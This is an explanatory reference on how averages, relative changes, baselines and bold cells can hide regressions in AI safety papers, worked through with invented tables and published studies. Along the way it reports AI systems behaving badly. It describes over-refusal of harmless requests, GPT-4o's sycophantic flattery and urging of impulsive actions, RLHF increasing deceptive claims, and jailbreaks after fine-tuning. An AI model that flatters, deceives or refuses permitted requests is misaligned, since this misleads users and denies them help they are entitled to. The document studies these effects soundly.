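# Reporting practices that hide regressions in machine learning safety papers

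## From a results table to a headline claim

In machine learning, a regression is a measure on which a new model or method does worse than the one researchers compare it with. The term comes from software, where it means a loss of performance after an update, and is unrelated to statistical regression. Regressions are likely in AI safety papers because they report many measures at once, and a change that improves one can worsen another. Most readers meet such a paper through its headline claim, the result stated in the title, abstract, summary sentence or launch post. A regression is hidden if it exists in the data but readers can't see it from the headline claim, or can't see it anywhere in the paper. Calling a regression hidden implies nothing about the authors' motives, and sometimes a developer is the first to describe it in public.

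### Reading a results table

Much of this research concerns large language models, which write text in reply to a prompt and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. To test a model, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, and report the scores in a table. Developers publish similar tables in system cards, the documents that report a model's safety tests at release. Each row is usually a model or method, and each column is a measure. The table below is invented but has a typical layout.

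| | Attack success rate (lower is better) | Over-refusal (lower is better) | Truthful answers (higher is better) | Maths accuracy (higher is better) | Mean, with every column turned so that higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | **8%** | **61%** | 71% | 76.0 |
| Method A | 14% | 10% | 60% | 70% | 76.5 |
| Method B | **5%** | 19% | 58% | **74%** | **77.0** |

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. Many of these prompts are "jailbreaks", written to get around a model's safeguards. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Bold type marks the best score in each column.

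The baseline is the model or method against which a new one is compared, here the first row. The choice of baseline can make a large difference to the improvement a paper reports. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) measured attack success rates of 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% for the second, third and fourth generations of Google's Gemma models. Gemma 4's rate is 21.4 percentage points lower than Gemma 3's but only 6.7 points lower than Gemma 2's (this reference's arithmetic). With three runs per model, the study presents the ordering as directional and does not claim statistical significance.

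Absolute change is the difference in percentage points. Method B lowers the attack success rate from 20% to 5%, an absolute change of 15 points. Relative change divides that difference by the starting value, so the same fall is a 75% reduction. The two can sound very different when the starting value is small. For example, a fall from 2% to 1% is a 50% reduction but only a one-point change.

An aggregate is one number, usually a mean, that summarises several measures, models or test items. In the last column, Method B's mean is one point above the baseline's. Averaging unlike quantities creates further problems. Amaral (2024), in *Effective Communication of Scientific Results*, calls averaging percentages a surprisingly common error in computing science.

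An author could write that Method B "cuts successful attacks by 75%", or that it "improves safety while raising average performance". The table supports both claims, but it equally supports the claim that Method B "more than doubles the refusal of harmless requests", since over-refusal rose from 8% to 19%.

### Telling a regression from noise

Method B also does worse on truthfulness, by three points, though that fall may be chance. A benchmark is a sample of the questions somebody could have asked, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with a measured result. For a score that is a simple share *p* of *n* independent questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas:

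standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

95% confidence interval = *p* ± 1.96 × standard error

If Method B's attack success rate of 5% is measured on 200 prompts, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 8%.

A difference is statistically significant, at the usual 5% level, when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Suppose that in every column of the invented table, each row was tested on 200 separate items. The 11-point rise in over-refusal then has an interval of roughly 4 to 18 points, so it is significant. The interval for truthfulness runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 7, so we can't tell from the table whether Method B made the model less truthful. The lack of a significant fall is only weak reassurance, because a test this small can miss a real regression.

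The size of a gap is a poor guide to its statistical significance. In Miller's example, also fictional, one model is ahead by 2.5 points on 5,000 maths problems and behind by 3.1 points on 164 programming problems, but only the smaller gap is significant. When both models answer the same questions, researchers can estimate the gap more precisely by comparing scores question by question, since the same questions tend to be hard for both models and that shared difficulty cancels out. Questions that come in related groups provide less information than the same number of independent questions, so ignoring the grouping can make results look more precise than they are. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

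Miller observes that industry practice is to put the best result in bold without necessarily testing it for statistical significance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts the rate at 16%. Error bars, where reported, may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Some reported regressions and gains are therefore noise, which can mislead readers because the headline result is usually a gain.

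### Why safety papers are exposed

Safety researchers want a model to resist attacks and to answer harmless requests, and these goals can conflict. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%. Real methods are less extreme, but those that make a model more cautious often lower the attack success rate and raise the over-refusal rate. A paper that reports only the attack success rate can therefore hide a regression.

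Truthfulness and agreeableness conflict in a similar way. People often like to hear that they are right, so training a model on users' approval may make it more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

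Results tables also have many cells because "harm" covers many subjects, and a model can be safe on one and unsafe on another. *aiXamine* (2026), a study of trade-offs across safety, security and privacy, found that xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two harm categories of one test and below 70 in three others. On the study's safety-alignment tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 16.8 points. A paper with ten such categories and four methods has 40 numbers to report, and an abstract has room for perhaps two, so any author has to leave out nearly all of them. Even if a method changed nothing, about half of its scores would come out a little lower than the baseline's by chance. An author who picks the flattering half after seeing the results is doing what medical researchers call selective reporting.

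### Three ways to lose sight of a regression

The mildest case is a regression that a paper reports in a table but leaves out of the headline, since readers can still find it and judge it for themselves. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) has such a table for WildGuard, a guard model (a model that screens text for harm). It lists 22 harm categories under three conditions: the original model, the model after further training on ordinary data, and the same model with the paper's proposed defence. The overall attack success rate was 9.2% originally, 17.1% after the further training and 3.6% with the defence. But the rate for physical harm appears to rise, from 0% in the first two conditions to 10% with the defence. This regression could easily be noise, because the table's percentages would fit a category of only ten prompts, in which case the whole increase comes from a single prompt (this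 reference's own arithmetic).

Readers have no such chance when an average hides the regression. If the invented table above had kept only its last column, Method B would look like the best of the three, and nobody outside the project could learn that over-refusal had more than doubled. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found real cases by breaking averages down by subject. It tested successive versions of two open models on 2,000 exam questions, asking each question ten times. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but it got reliably worse on more physics questions than it improved on. Alibaba's Qwen 3 gained 2.8 points over Qwen 2.5 but got worse on law. These tests measure knowledge rather than safety, but an average can hide a regression in a harm category in the same way. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally for publishing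 results by group or category, because any aggregate can obscure where a model fails.

Readers are worst placed to spot a regression when the researchers never measured what got worse. The best-documented example is the GPT-4o update, and the account comes from OpenAI itself. The company completed the rollout on 25 April 2025. Its standard evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The released model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. No evaluation in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of candour. The regression therefore could not have appeared in any launch table, and a reader with every number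 OpenAI had collected for the launch would probably have approved the update too. OpenAI has since said that it is adding sycophancy evaluations.

### Negative flips

Averaging can conceal a regression inside a single column as well, because a score on a benchmark is itself an average over items. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied this in image classifiers. They call an item a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong, and a positive flip if the reverse happens. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two:

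change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips (each as a share of all items)

Take 100 jailbreak prompts, and count a refusal as the right answer. The old model refuses 70 of them and the new model 75.

| | New model refuses | New model complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model refused | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Old model complied | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

A paper would report that the attack success rate fell from 30% to 25%. But six prompts that used to fail now get a harmful answer. The totals are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 25 of these negative flips, so readers can't tell how many occurred without seeing the results for each prompt.

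In practice, replacing a model usually causes some negative flips, which are inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. When Yan and colleagues replaced a small image classifier with a larger one, the error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%, but 4.89% of all images were negative flips. By this reference's calculation, the larger model corrected 9.28% of images, for a net improvement of 4.39 points. Even two networks that had the same accuracy of 78.3% and differed only in their random starting values disagreed on 10.4% of images.

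Later work found the same in language models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that when models were compressed to make them cheaper to run, their accuracy barely changed, but some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) looked at 145 evaluations in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of them, the two models disagreed on more than 7% of items. In the most extreme case, a 198-question test, it would have been true to report "no change in accuracy" even though 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17.17% went from wrong to right.

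How large a regression looks depends partly on the denominator. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 on 3,000 exam questions. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, yet the new model failed 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly. Sheng and Lu divide by those 1,245 and get a negative flip rate of 29.3%. Yan and colleagues divide by all items, which would give 12.2% here (this report's calculation).

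Some of these flips are noise, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Cacioli compared single-run results for the Llama pair with his repeated runs and found that a quarter of the items that seemed to change had not changed reliably. The single runs also missed 42% of the items that had changed reliably. For the Qwen pair, the number of worsened items was within the range that randomly shuffling the version labels could produce. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) gives a firmer estimate for commercial models, with 50 trials per item. In the six comparisons where the overall score improved, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items still got reliably worse.

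A net gain seems a fair basis for comparing benchmark scores, but it is less convincing for someone who depends on particular items. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search application whose tests all passed with GPT-4-32k, while 98% and 97.3% passed with two newer models. Those failures were enough to break the company's automated release process. Offsetting losses against gains is even harder to justify in safety, because a new refusal on one subject does nothing for a person harmed by a new answer on another, and an attacker needs only the prompts that work. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends this concern from ordinary accuracy to robustness against attack. Weak spots can also move without any deliberate change by the developer. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang,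 Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models with the same data and safety training fail on noticeably different prompts when only the random seed of their initial training differs.

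## Averaging percentage changes across different measures

An author can summarize several measures in one number by averaging their percentage changes. The average may be an improvement even if half of the measures got worse. The table below uses invented figures to compare an old model with its replacement.

| Measure | Old model | New model | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
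| Attack success rate (lower is better) | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points better | 75% better |
| Toxic replies (lower is better) | 10% | 9% | 1 point better | 10% better |
| Over-refusal (lower is better) | 20% | 26% | 6 points worse | 30% worse |
| Truthful answers (higher is better) | 60% | 54% | 6 points worse | 10% worse |

mean relative change = (75 + 10 − 30 − 10)/4 = 11.25% better

mean absolute change = (1.5 + 1 − 6 − 6)/4 = about 2.4 points worse

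An abstract could correctly report "an average improvement of 11%" without disclosing that the new model refuses more harmless requests and gives fewer truthful answers. The whole gain comes from the attack success rate, since the other three measures average a 10% loss. The average also depends on only a few attacks. If researchers used 200 adversarial prompts, four attacks worked on the old model and one on the new. Two more successful attacks on the new model would change the average to a 1.25% loss.

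Averaging shop discounts leads to the same mistake. If a shop takes 50% off a £2 pen and 10% off a £200 coat, the mean discount is 30%, but a customer who buys both saves only about 10% of the bill.

### Same data, different averages

Restating a measure can alter the mean relative change. A fall in truthful answers from 60% to 54% is a 10% decrease, but it can also be reported as a rise in untruthful answers from 40% to 46%, which is a 15% increase. This lowers the mean improvement from 11.25% to 10%. If all four measures are reported as success rates, the new model answers truthfully 54% of the time instead of 60%, resists 99.5% of attacks instead of 98%, gives non-toxic replies 91% of the time instead of 90%, and answers 74% of harmless requests instead of 80%. The mean relative change is then a loss of 3.7%. The mean absolute change is a loss of 2.4 points however the measures are stated.

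The choice of baseline matters even more. If the developer goes back from the new model to the old one, the new model becomes the baseline. Attack success then rises from 0.5% to 2%, a 300% increase, and the mean change across the four measures is a loss of about 69%. But if the original switch had cut failures by 11%, undoing it should raise them by only about 13%.

To see where the discrepancy comes from, write every measure as a failure rate. Call the old model's rate on measure *i* *aᵢ* and the new model's *bᵢ*, and let *n* be the number of measures. The two averages are:

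old model as baseline: (1/*n*) Σ *bᵢ*/*aᵢ* = (0.25 + 0.90 + 1.30 + 1.15)/4 = 0.90

new model as baseline: (1/*n*) Σ *aᵢ*/*bᵢ* = (4.00 + 1.11 + 0.77 + 0.87)/4 = 1.69

If the two averages were consistent, the second would be the reciprocal of the first, here 1.11. The second is always larger than that unless every measure changes by the same factor, because opposite changes don't cancel in an arithmetic mean. Halving one measure and doubling another, for example, gives a mean ratio of 1¼ rather than 1. Each model can even look worse than the other. If attack success had fallen only to 1.4%, the new model would average 1% more failures than the old one, and the old model would average 4% more than the new.

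Dividing by the baseline also gives each measure a hidden weight. With the old model as baseline, a one-point change in attack success counts as much as a ten-point change in over-refusal, because the old rates were 2% and 20%. With the new model as baseline, it counts as much as a 52-point change in over-refusal. These weights depend only on how often the baseline model failed, not on a judgment about which harm is worse.

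### What the geometric mean fixes

The geometric mean multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. The geometric mean of the ratios is the same as the ratio of the two models' geometric means:

(*b₁*/*a₁* × … × *bₙ*/*aₙ*)^(1/*n*) = (*b₁* × … × *bₙ*)^(1/*n*) ÷ (*a₁* × … × *aₙ*)^(1/*n*)

Swapping the two models therefore turns the result upside down and changes nothing else. If researchers divide both models' scores by those of a third model, the third model's scores cancel. For the invented table:

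(0.25 × 0.90 × 1.30 × 1.15)^(1/4) = 0.76

The author can now report "24% fewer failures". Reversing the comparison gives 31% more failures, which is consistent because 1/0.76 is about 1.3. But readers learn no more about over-refusal and truthfulness from this headline than from the previous one, and the apparent gain has more than doubled.

The harmonic mean divides *n* by the sum of the reciprocals, which gives 0.59 here, or "41% fewer failures". This is the reciprocal of 1.69, the arithmetic mean of the ratios when the new model is the baseline. An author can get an improvement of 10%, 24% or 41% from the same four ratios by choosing the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean.

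The geometric mean also doesn't solve the problem of restating measures. It gives 0.96 for the four success rates, a decline of about 4%. A drop in attack success from 2% to 0.5% divides the failure rate by four but raises the success rate by only 1.5%, so it improves the mean far more when the results are stated as failure rates.

Zeros also distort the geometric mean. If the last successful attack had failed too, the geometric mean of the failure ratios would be zero, or "100% fewer failures", regardless of the other measures. One more successful attack would have cut the headline reduction from 24% to 9%. Researchers can avoid zeros by setting a minimum value. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI video production, raises any component below 0.05 to 0.05 before multiplying. But the choice of minimum affects the result. With no successful attacks, the invented table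 would give 49% fewer failures with a minimum of 0.1% and 71% fewer with a minimum of 0.01%.

### Forty years of argument about means

Computer designers met the same problem when they compared machines by running several programs on each. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) warned that dividing each result by a reference machine's and taking the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions, and they recommended the geometric mean instead. Amaral illustrates the problem with invented running times for four programs. Averaging one set of ratios makes a modified system appear 2.6 times faster than the original, and averaging the inverse ratios makes it appear 2.6 times slower. The geometric mean shows no difference, but the modified system is 1.6 times faster in total running time.

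Smith (1988) based a reply on that last figure, in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*. Smith's premise was that the fastest computer is the one that finishes the work first. The geometric mean gives the same ranking for every baseline, but Smith objected that it can be "consistently wrong". In one of Fleming and Wallace's own examples, the geometric mean ranks one processor as the fastest of three, though that processor takes the longest to run the weighted mix of programs. Smith also gives an example with three computers and two programs of 100 million operations each.

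| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Time for program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean speed (million operations per second) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 is ten times as fast as Computer 3 by the arithmetic mean of their speeds, but it takes 25 times as long to do the work. Only the harmonic mean of the speeds agrees with the total time. Smith therefore recommended using the harmonic mean for speeds and the arithmetic mean for times, and dividing by a baseline only after averaging.

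Smith's solution works because running times can be added. A second saved on one program is worth as much as a second saved on another, at least to somebody who has to run both. Safety measures have no common unit, so before researchers can combine harmful answers and refused requests into one total, they must decide how bad each one is.

Shavrina and Malykh (2021) brought the debate to language models in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, which recalculated four public rankings using the geometric and harmonic means. Humans moved from 16th place to first on GLUE, a set of language tasks, and from third to first on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The order on two multilingual benchmarks, XTREME and XGLUE, did not change because the gaps between the models were large.

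On SuperGLUE, however, humans moved into first place because the set of tasks changed, not because the type of mean did. The published arithmetic averages match the scores on eight tasks, while Shavrina and Malykh's new means also include two diagnostic tests on which humans did better than the leading model, DeBERTa. In our recalculation, DeBERTa leads on the original eight tasks and humans lead on all ten, whichever of the three means is used. The arithmetic means over all ten are 89.4 for humans and 88.3 for DeBERTa. The ten-task totals that Shavrina and Malykh report imply the same order. The GLUE result deserves the same check.

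Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, argues that the right mean depends on its purpose. A researcher who repeats one measurement wants a typical value, so the mean should depend on the distribution of the data. Comparing systems across different tests requires a score, so the mean should depend on what the user cares about. Nematallah recommends the geometric mean if equal relative changes matter equally. If equal absolute changes matter equally, the arithmetic mean is right when the measurement is proportional to what the user cares about, and the harmonic mean is right when it is inversely proportional. Both may need weights. Dividing the results by a baseline before averaging them is unnecessary at best.

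For computer benchmarks, Nematallah favours relative changes. One program in a standard suite takes 503 seconds on one machine and another takes 113, but that doesn't make the first 4.5 times as important. In safety, however, harm is often proportional to the number of failures. If ten million people make harmless requests, each additional percentage point of over-refusal means 100,000 more refusals, whether the old rate was 2% or 20%. In such cases, Nematallah's rule suggests a weighted arithmetic mean of the rates themselves. With equal weights, this gives the 2.4-point loss in the invented example.

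Readers often can't tell which mean an author used. Nematallah reports that most work at MICRO 2023, a computer architecture conference, did not specify the mean. A survey discussed in "How often headline claims survive reanalysis" recomputed the means in 50 security papers.

### Alternatives to an average

An author who wants a short summary can also report the largest loss or the number of measures that improved. The table below compares these summaries with the averages, using the same invented data.

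| Summary | Result | Can readers tell that a measure got worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of relative changes | 11% better | No |
| The same, with every measure as a success rate | 4% worse | Not if some gains are large enough |
| Geometric mean of failure ratios | 24% fewer failures | No |
| Arithmetic mean of absolute changes | 2.4 points worse | Not if some gains are large enough |
| Worst relative change | 30% more over-refusal | Yes, one measure |
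| Count | Two better, two worse | Yes, but not which or by how much |
| All four changes | 1.5 and 1 points better, 6 and 6 points worse | Yes |

The worst change, or minimum, is useful when any serious regression would be unacceptable, because gains on other measures can't offset it. But the minimum tends to fall as researchers add measures. If a model is unchanged on ten measures and chance is equally likely to move each score slightly up or down, independently of the others, at least one will look worse 99.9% of the time. The minimum therefore needs a confidence interval, preferably one that accounts for the number of measures. The minimum also leaves out the second regression in the table.

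Counting how many measures improved and how many got worse avoids most of the problems with ratios. The count stays the same if an author restates truthfulness as an error rate, and swapping the models just swaps the wins and losses. But a one-point gain counts as much as a six-point loss. Authors can also change the count by dividing a measure into parts. If they reported attack success separately for three kinds of jailbreak and all three improved, "two better, two worse" would become "four better, two worse".

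Researchers can avoid these problems for the measures they took by publishing every change. Four changes would fit in one sentence of an abstract. With 40, readers need a guide to the table, and whoever writes that guide has to decide what to emphasise.

### Why people still want one number

Even with the full table available, a developer who has to choose which version of a model to release must decide whether fewer successful attacks are worth more refusals. Smith accepted that performance might have many dimensions, but thought people would compare single numbers anyway and should at least use a good one.

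*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) makes a similar case for a score from 0 to 100 that rates how efficiently organisations spend money on AI. It compares this to the American ENERGY STAR score for buildings, which reduces a complex question to one number that a non-technical reader can act on. All three authors are affiliated with Yasu, a company that offers a dashboard for AI costs. The index is unrelated to safety, but its main scoring method illustrates how the choice of weights can go wrong. It gives each organisation the weights most favourable to it, as long as no organisation would score above the maximum with those weights. Seven of the 39 organisations got a perfect score, several of them with nearly all the weight on one of three measures. The paper discloses this and uses a modified method to reduce the influence of outliers. An author who chose weights after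 seeing the invented table could similarly put all the weight on attack success and report a 75% improvement.

A single number is easier to defend if its weights are explicit. Suppose a point of toxicity, over-refusal or untruthfulness costs one unit of harm, and a point of attack success costs *w* units. The new model is better overall if:

1.5*w* + 1 − 6 − 6 > 0, or *w* > 7.3

Somebody who thinks a successful attack is 20 times as bad as a refused harmless request should prefer the new model, and somebody who thinks it is three times as bad should keep the old one. They can agree on the data and still disagree about *w*. Choosing a model by the 11% average improvement means using weights that neither of them chose. A developer could also decide without weights, by setting a limit for each measure in advance and rejecting any model that exceeds any of them.

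### What preference training did to five measures

A real example is *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025), which studied how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects five aspects of trustworthiness. RLHF is a common way of making chatbots more helpful and less harmful. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. The researchers used four models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters and about 100,000 examples from a public set of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then separately applied two methods, PPO, which uses a second model that predicts people's preferences, and DPO, which learns directly from the pairs.

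| Measure | What Li and colleagues tested | Average change after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Failure to recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% better |
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations of a sentence | Negligible |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | 150% worse |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% worse |
| Privacy | Revealing personal details the model was told to protect | 12% worse |

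Li and colleagues report these regressions themselves, warning in their abstract that reverse effects are common and listing all five results in their introduction. They give no overall average. Counting toxicity as zero, it would be a loss of 31%, mostly because of bias (this reference calculated this average and the others below). Without bias, the other four measures average a loss of only 1.5%. RLHF made one of those four much better and another much worse, but a reader who saw only their average might conclude that it had made almost no difference.

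The mean percentage change also depends on the baseline. Applying RLHF produced a mean loss of 31%, but undoing it would produce a mean improvement of 12% if the published averages came from a single model. The geometric mean, with truthfulness inverted so that a higher score is worse on every measure, gives a loss of 21%, or about 1% if the bias measure is excluded.

Absolute changes are easier to interpret. The share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell by about 17 points, from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO. Agreement with biased statements rose from less than 40% to more than 80%. Bias therefore worsened by more than twice as many points as ethics improved, and by nearly five times as much in relative terms.

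The two results may also be related. Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF made the models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain the rise in bias. On the bias test, "yes" is always the bad answer. On the ethics test, the model has to say whether an action is wrong, and every action is, so "yes" is always correct. If a model became more likely to say "yes" but its moral judgement stayed the same, it would do worse on the bias test and better on the ethics test, and an average would count this one change as both a loss and a gain.

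The ethics gain is also less certain than it looks from one figure. Li and colleagues posted an earlier version in 2024 that used some different models and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of reading the model's answer. In the largest model in that version, PPO reduced the share of wrong actions missed from 37.8% to 20.5%, but DPO raised it to 53.9%. The earlier version summarised the results with ticks and crosses, and PPO got a tick on only one of the five measures.

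Later work found a much larger effect on honesty in some situations. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the rate of deceptive claims rose after RLHF from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model did not know the truth, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it knew that the truth was unfavourable. The paper concludes that RLHF amplifies deception more when the truth is unknown. This holds in percentage points (63.6 against 56.1) but not in relative terms, since the first rate roughly quadrupled and the second grew nearly sixfold.

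*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examines training that teaches models to reason step by step, rather than preference training. It compares reasoning models with the models they came from on six aspects of trustworthiness. Its summary figure shows all six getting worse, with safety falling from 80% to 20%. The figure combines different training methods, as its caption discloses. The safety result comes from models trained on a stronger model's output, the stereotyping result from models trained by reinforcement learning, and the other four from models trained on worked examples of reasoning.

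This selection leaves out some improvements. The models trained on worked examples gave slightly fewer stereotyped answers than their baselines to ordinary prompts (4.46% against 4.91%), and fewer to prompts that pushed them to be biased against a particular group (19.86% against 26.55%). Most of Kini and colleagues' other results for these models are regressions, and some are severe. For example, toxicity rose from 17.72% to 41.93% with an ordinary system prompt. Accuracy on the ethics questions fell from 59.1% to 25.7%, but refusals rose from 0.5% to 82.7%, so much of that drop may reflect refusals rather than bad judgments.

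*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a broader comparison of published reasoning models, was more favourable to some training methods. It found that models trained with both worked examples and reinforcement learning were generally more truthful and safer than models trained with only one of the two. The models also differed in their original training data and system prompts, and the paper presents the pattern as a correlation. Kini and colleagues compared each model with its own predecessor, which gives better evidence of what the training itself changed.

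## Average columns and bold cells in papers on safe fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a chatbot to a new job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that job. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), a safety-trained version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 3.33% of test prompts before fine-tuning on a benign task and to 32.33% afterwards. Researchers have proposed many defences, and each has to keep the model safe while letting it learn the new job.

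Papers on defences for safe fine-tuning report at least two measures. The first is usually a harmful score, the attack success rate as judged by a second model. Some researchers instead count refusals by searching for stock phrases. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this method detects a refusal but not whether the refusal was effective, and recommends reporting both kinds of measure. The second measure is usefulness, such as accuracy on the new task. Some papers add a column that combines the two.

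### One average and its two parts

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) has an average column. Its defence, Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), filters a training set of 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. SOT weights the examples so that the data resembles 50 trusted examples and differs from 5,000 known harmful ones. It then drops the lowest-weighted fifth and trains on the rest.

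The main table compares SOT with ordinary fine-tuning and eight other methods, on two models and four tasks. One language model judged whether answers to 1,000 adversarial prompts were harmful. For three of the tasks, another judge rated 1,000 answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The fourth task, AGNews, is sorting news stories, so the researchers measured accuracy. They combine the results as follows:

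average score = ½ × (usefulness + 1 − harmful score)

Usefulness is either the accuracy or the helpfulness rating divided by five. SOT has the highest average in all eight comparisons. The table below shows the components beside the averages. Each cell lists ordinary fine-tuning first and SOT second. Bold marks a regression rather than the best result.

| Model and task | Harmful score | Usefulness | Average score | Most useful of the ten methods |
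|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, SlimOrca | 42.6% → 19.7% | 3.764 → 3.895 | 0.663 → 0.791 | SOT |
| Llama 3.1, AGNews | 29.1% → 5.4% | **87.6% → 85.9%** | 0.793 → 0.903 | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| Llama 3.1, MetaMathQA | 37.1% → 3.3% | 3.457 → 3.602 | 0.660 → 0.844 | ALPAGASUS (3.884) |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 40.3% → 7.4% | 3.954 → 4.114 | 0.694 → 0.874 | SOT |
| Qwen 3, SlimOrca | 64.9% → 16.6% | **3.633 → 3.559** | 0.539 → 0.773 | Ordinary fine-tuning |
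| Qwen 3, AGNews | 62.6% → 23.9% | **90.4% → 89.3%** | 0.639 → 0.827 | Ordinary fine-tuning, tied with SaLoRA |
| Qwen 3, MetaMathQA | 67.0% → 21.3% | **3.614 → 3.472** | 0.526 → 0.741 | BDS (3.771) |
| Qwen 3, GSM8K | 66.5% → 23.1% | 3.890 → 4.122 | 0.557 → 0.796 | SOT |

The researchers deserve credit for printing both components, because nobody could find the four regressions from the averages alone. The abstract calls SOT's performance on the new tasks "competitive", which is fair. The introduction makes a stronger claim, that SOT improves safety "without compromising performance on downstream tasks", although usefulness fell in half of the comparisons. The falls are small, and the two in accuracy could easily be chance. The safety gains are at least 22.9 points, far more than chance in the choice of prompts would explain.

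An appendix contains a larger regression, on Gemma 3, where AGNews accuracy fell from 89.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 81.8% with SOT. If both figures come from 1,000 stories, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 5 to 11 points (this reference's arithmetic). The text still calls SOT's accuracy "competitive". SOT also cut the harmful score from 68.3% to 13.3%, so it has the highest average there too.

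### What equal weights assume

Equal weights make one percentage point of harmful answers worth one percentage point of accuracy, or 0.05 on the five-point helpfulness scale. But the two percentages come from different prompts, so what this weighting means in practice depends on who uses the model. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is adversarial and the rest ask the model to sort news stories. In 100,000 requests, a one-point rise in the harmful score means one more harmful answer, and a one-point fall in accuracy means about 1,000 more sorting mistakes. Equal weights then make one harmful answer as bad as about 1,000 sorting mistakes. If half the requests were adversarial, one harmful answer would be only as bad as one sorting mistake.

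Usefulness is the rating divided by five, and the lowest possible rating is 1, so usefulness can't fall below 0.2. A model that refused every request, and got the lowest rating each time, would have an average score of (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. That is higher than ordinary fine-tuning scored on any of Qwen 3's three rated tasks.

To test how much the weights matter, let usefulness count *k* times as much as safety:

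weighted score = (*k* × usefulness + 1 − harmful score)/(*k* + 1)

By this reference's calculations, SOT stays first in all eight comparisons whether usefulness counts three times as much as safety or a third as much. The order of the other methods changes more. The table below shows four of the ten methods on AGNews with Llama 3.1.

| Method | Accuracy | Harmful score | Rank, safety counts triple | Rank, equal weights | Rank, usefulness counts triple |
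|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOT | 85.9% | 5.4% | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| DSIR | 75.7% | 9.0% | 2nd | 2nd | 10th |
| SafeInstr | 87.2% | 25.6% | 4th | 4th | 2nd |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.6% | 29.1% | 7th | 5th | 4th |

DSIR, which selects training data by its similarity to safe examples, drops from second place to last when usefulness counts triple. A developer who couldn't use SOT and chose DSIR for its second-place average would get a model nearly 12 points less accurate than one produced by ordinary fine-tuning.

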